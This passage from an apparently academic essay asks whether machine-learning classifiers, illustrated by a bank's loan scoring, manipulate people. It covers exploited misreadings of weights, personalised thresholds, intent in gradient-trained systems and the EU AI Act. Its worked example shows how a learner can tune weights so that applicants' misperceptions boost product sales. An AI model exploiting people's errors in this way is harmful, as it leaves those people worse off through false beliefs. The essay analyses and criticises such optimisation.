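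The bank with one public threshold of 0.7 is designing incentives. People can still object to what qualified applicants have to spend, and the bank can respond by including that burden in its objective.

The useless credential resembles the credit lines in the earlier bank example, which helped nobody. If applicants know this and open the lines only to get the loan, they have no false belief, and the accounts based on hidden influence and mistakes don't apply. Grant's standards still give a reason to object, because a rule that rewarded savings was just as accurate without the waste. The objection is weaker if no such rule exists, because a wasteful test may then be the only way for people who will repay to prove it.

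As an example of a learner that profits when people misread its weights, suppose a bank scores applicants on a weighted average of their savings, with weight 0.8, and their use of a financial product the bank sells, with weight 0.2. An applicant has 0.4 on both features and needs a score of 0.6 to get a loan worth 1. Each extra unit of savings costs 1, and each extra unit of the product costs 0.4. The applicant's best plan is to raise savings by 0.25, at a cost of 0.25.

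With a distortion in line with the estimates of Ebrahimi and colleagues, the applicant reads the weights as 0.68 and 0.32, so the product looks like the cheaper way to reach 0.6. The applicant pays the bank 0.25 for more of the product, scores only 0.53, and doesn't get the loan.

Suppose the bank trains its weights to increase sales of the product and differentiates through this misreading. It needs to keep the weight on savings at 0.75 or more to predict repayment well. Gradient steps raise that weight from 0.8 to about 0.83, beyond which the applicant would switch to savings. The applicant now spends 0.28 and reaches a score of only 0.52. The bank earns more by making its product count for less, because people who overrate the product buy more of it to make up the difference. If the applicant read the weights correctly, the bank would sell nothing at any savings weight of 0.75 or more.

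This is the clearest case of manipulation among the four. The applicant acts on a false belief and is worse off, and the bank's sales depend on that belief. Although the bank publishes the correct weights, the applicant can't see that it chose them because people misread them.

Including people's errors in a response model isn't wrong in itself. Lv and colleagues, for example, model users' biases to classify people more accurately. But the same derivatives can be used for accuracy or for manipulation. Ebrahimi and colleagues give a loss for a firm that knows about the bias, and the weights appear in it twice, as the rule the firm applies and as the distorted version that people respond to. The firm can therefore lower its loss by changing how people misread the rule, even if it originally wanted only accuracy.

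Personal thresholds can also make applicants spend more than a public threshold would. Under a public threshold of 0.7, an applicant who starts at 0.75 gets a loan without spending anything. A personal threshold just under 0.95 would make the same applicant spend almost the loan's full value. If applicants raise their scores by paying for the bank's services, such thresholds bring the bank the most revenue and leave applicants with almost no benefit.

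If people know how the bank sets their thresholds, nobody is deceived or making a mistake. The wrong is closer to exploitation, because the bank takes nearly all the benefit from people who have no better option. The bank's approach also fails Grant's test of purpose, since the thresholds no longer serve to identify who will repay.

Personalisation can easily become covert, because applicants who see only their own threshold may assume that it applies to everyone. It also makes outside checks harder. Carroll and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that firms using personalised marketing may produce so many versions that they can't monitor or recover them all.

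The accounts differ most over people who make no mistake but have no good alternative. Their treatment can count as manipulation if manipulation is defined by pressure, but not if it is defined by hidden influence or mistakes. Some philosophers think we can judge such cases without settling the definition. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that prompts the charge and asking whether it is objectionable. The remedy also depends on that feature: clearer explanations and a different objective when people misread the weights, a better measurement when a credential is useless, and competition or limits on personalisation when thresholds are set for each person.

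Even exploiting mistakes may sometimes be justified. For example, a learner could choose weights that people misread, and the misreading could lead them to save more, which benefits them. Many philosophers would still consider this a wrong, though one that the benefits might outweigh. They would prefer the learner to explain the weights if that worked as well. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, but he uses the word broadly enough to include harmless ways of easing social awkwardness.

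### Can a gradient supply intent?

Carroll and colleagues define intent in a way that doesn't require a mind. This is relevant because a firm accused of exploiting people's mistakes might say that nobody meant to do it, since an optimiser found the weights. They also describe a stricter version, inspired by criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it.

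These conditions are hard to check when a system's model of the world is implicit in a neural network. In strategic training, the learner has an explicit one, the response model. The alternatives are the other parameter values, the training program computes the features that users will present, and the benefit is a lower loss. Training with the full gradient therefore meets all four conditions, at least when the response model is accurate and the search works.

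The deployed classifier doesn't meet the conditions for intent, because applying a fixed threshold of 0.7 involves no prediction of its effect and no choice between alternatives. If there is intent, it lies in the training process and in the people who set it up.

Carroll and colleagues also mention a test of whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. If applicants could profitably raise their scores by 0.3 instead of 0.2, a bank that follows the full effect of its threshold would move it from 0.7 to 0.8. The test distinguishes this bank from one that ignores responses, which would stay at 0.5. But a bank that only retrains on the latest data, in small steps, would also move its threshold, from 0.6 to 0.65, without planning for anyone's response. Adapting to people therefore doesn't prove an intent to influence them.

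Intending to influence people is also different from intending to mislead them. The bank with the 0.7 threshold chooses it because some applicants will find it too costly to reach, which works even if they understand the classifier fully. The bank that sells the product chooses its weights because applicants will misunderstand them. It could remove that motive by predicting sales during training as if applicants read the weights correctly. Predicted sales would then be zero at every weight it can use, so the gradient from sales would no longer push the weight towards 0.83.

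The question is harder when nobody has written a response model, such as when head office copies whichever branch's classifier gets the best results. The encyclopedia discusses a similar algorithm, which tries out versions of a website and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that such an algorithm only does something like manipulation. Michael Klenk's answer is that manipulators are careless about whether their influence reveals good reasons to people. Marcia Baron similarly argues that people can manipulate by aiming for a result and being reckless about how they get it.

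Carelessness seems the better standard for judging firms that select on results without checking what produces them. Under this standard, a firm also cannot escape blame by staying ignorant of how its system works. A firm that puts users' errors into its loss function has less of an excuse, because it knew about the errors and chose what to reward.

### The ban in European law

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which appeared before lawmakers agreed on the final text, links "purposefully" to a systematic pattern of behaviour, as opposed to chance,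 and doesn't require a system to reason as a human does. The final text applies whether distortion is the objective or only the effect. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A clearly published threshold is therefore unlikely to break the ban. The bank that profits from misread weights is more likely to break it, but a regulator would have to show significant harm, and losing a quarter of a loan's value on a useless purchase might not be enough. A separate ban, which also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It could apply to personal thresholds aimed at people in financial distress.
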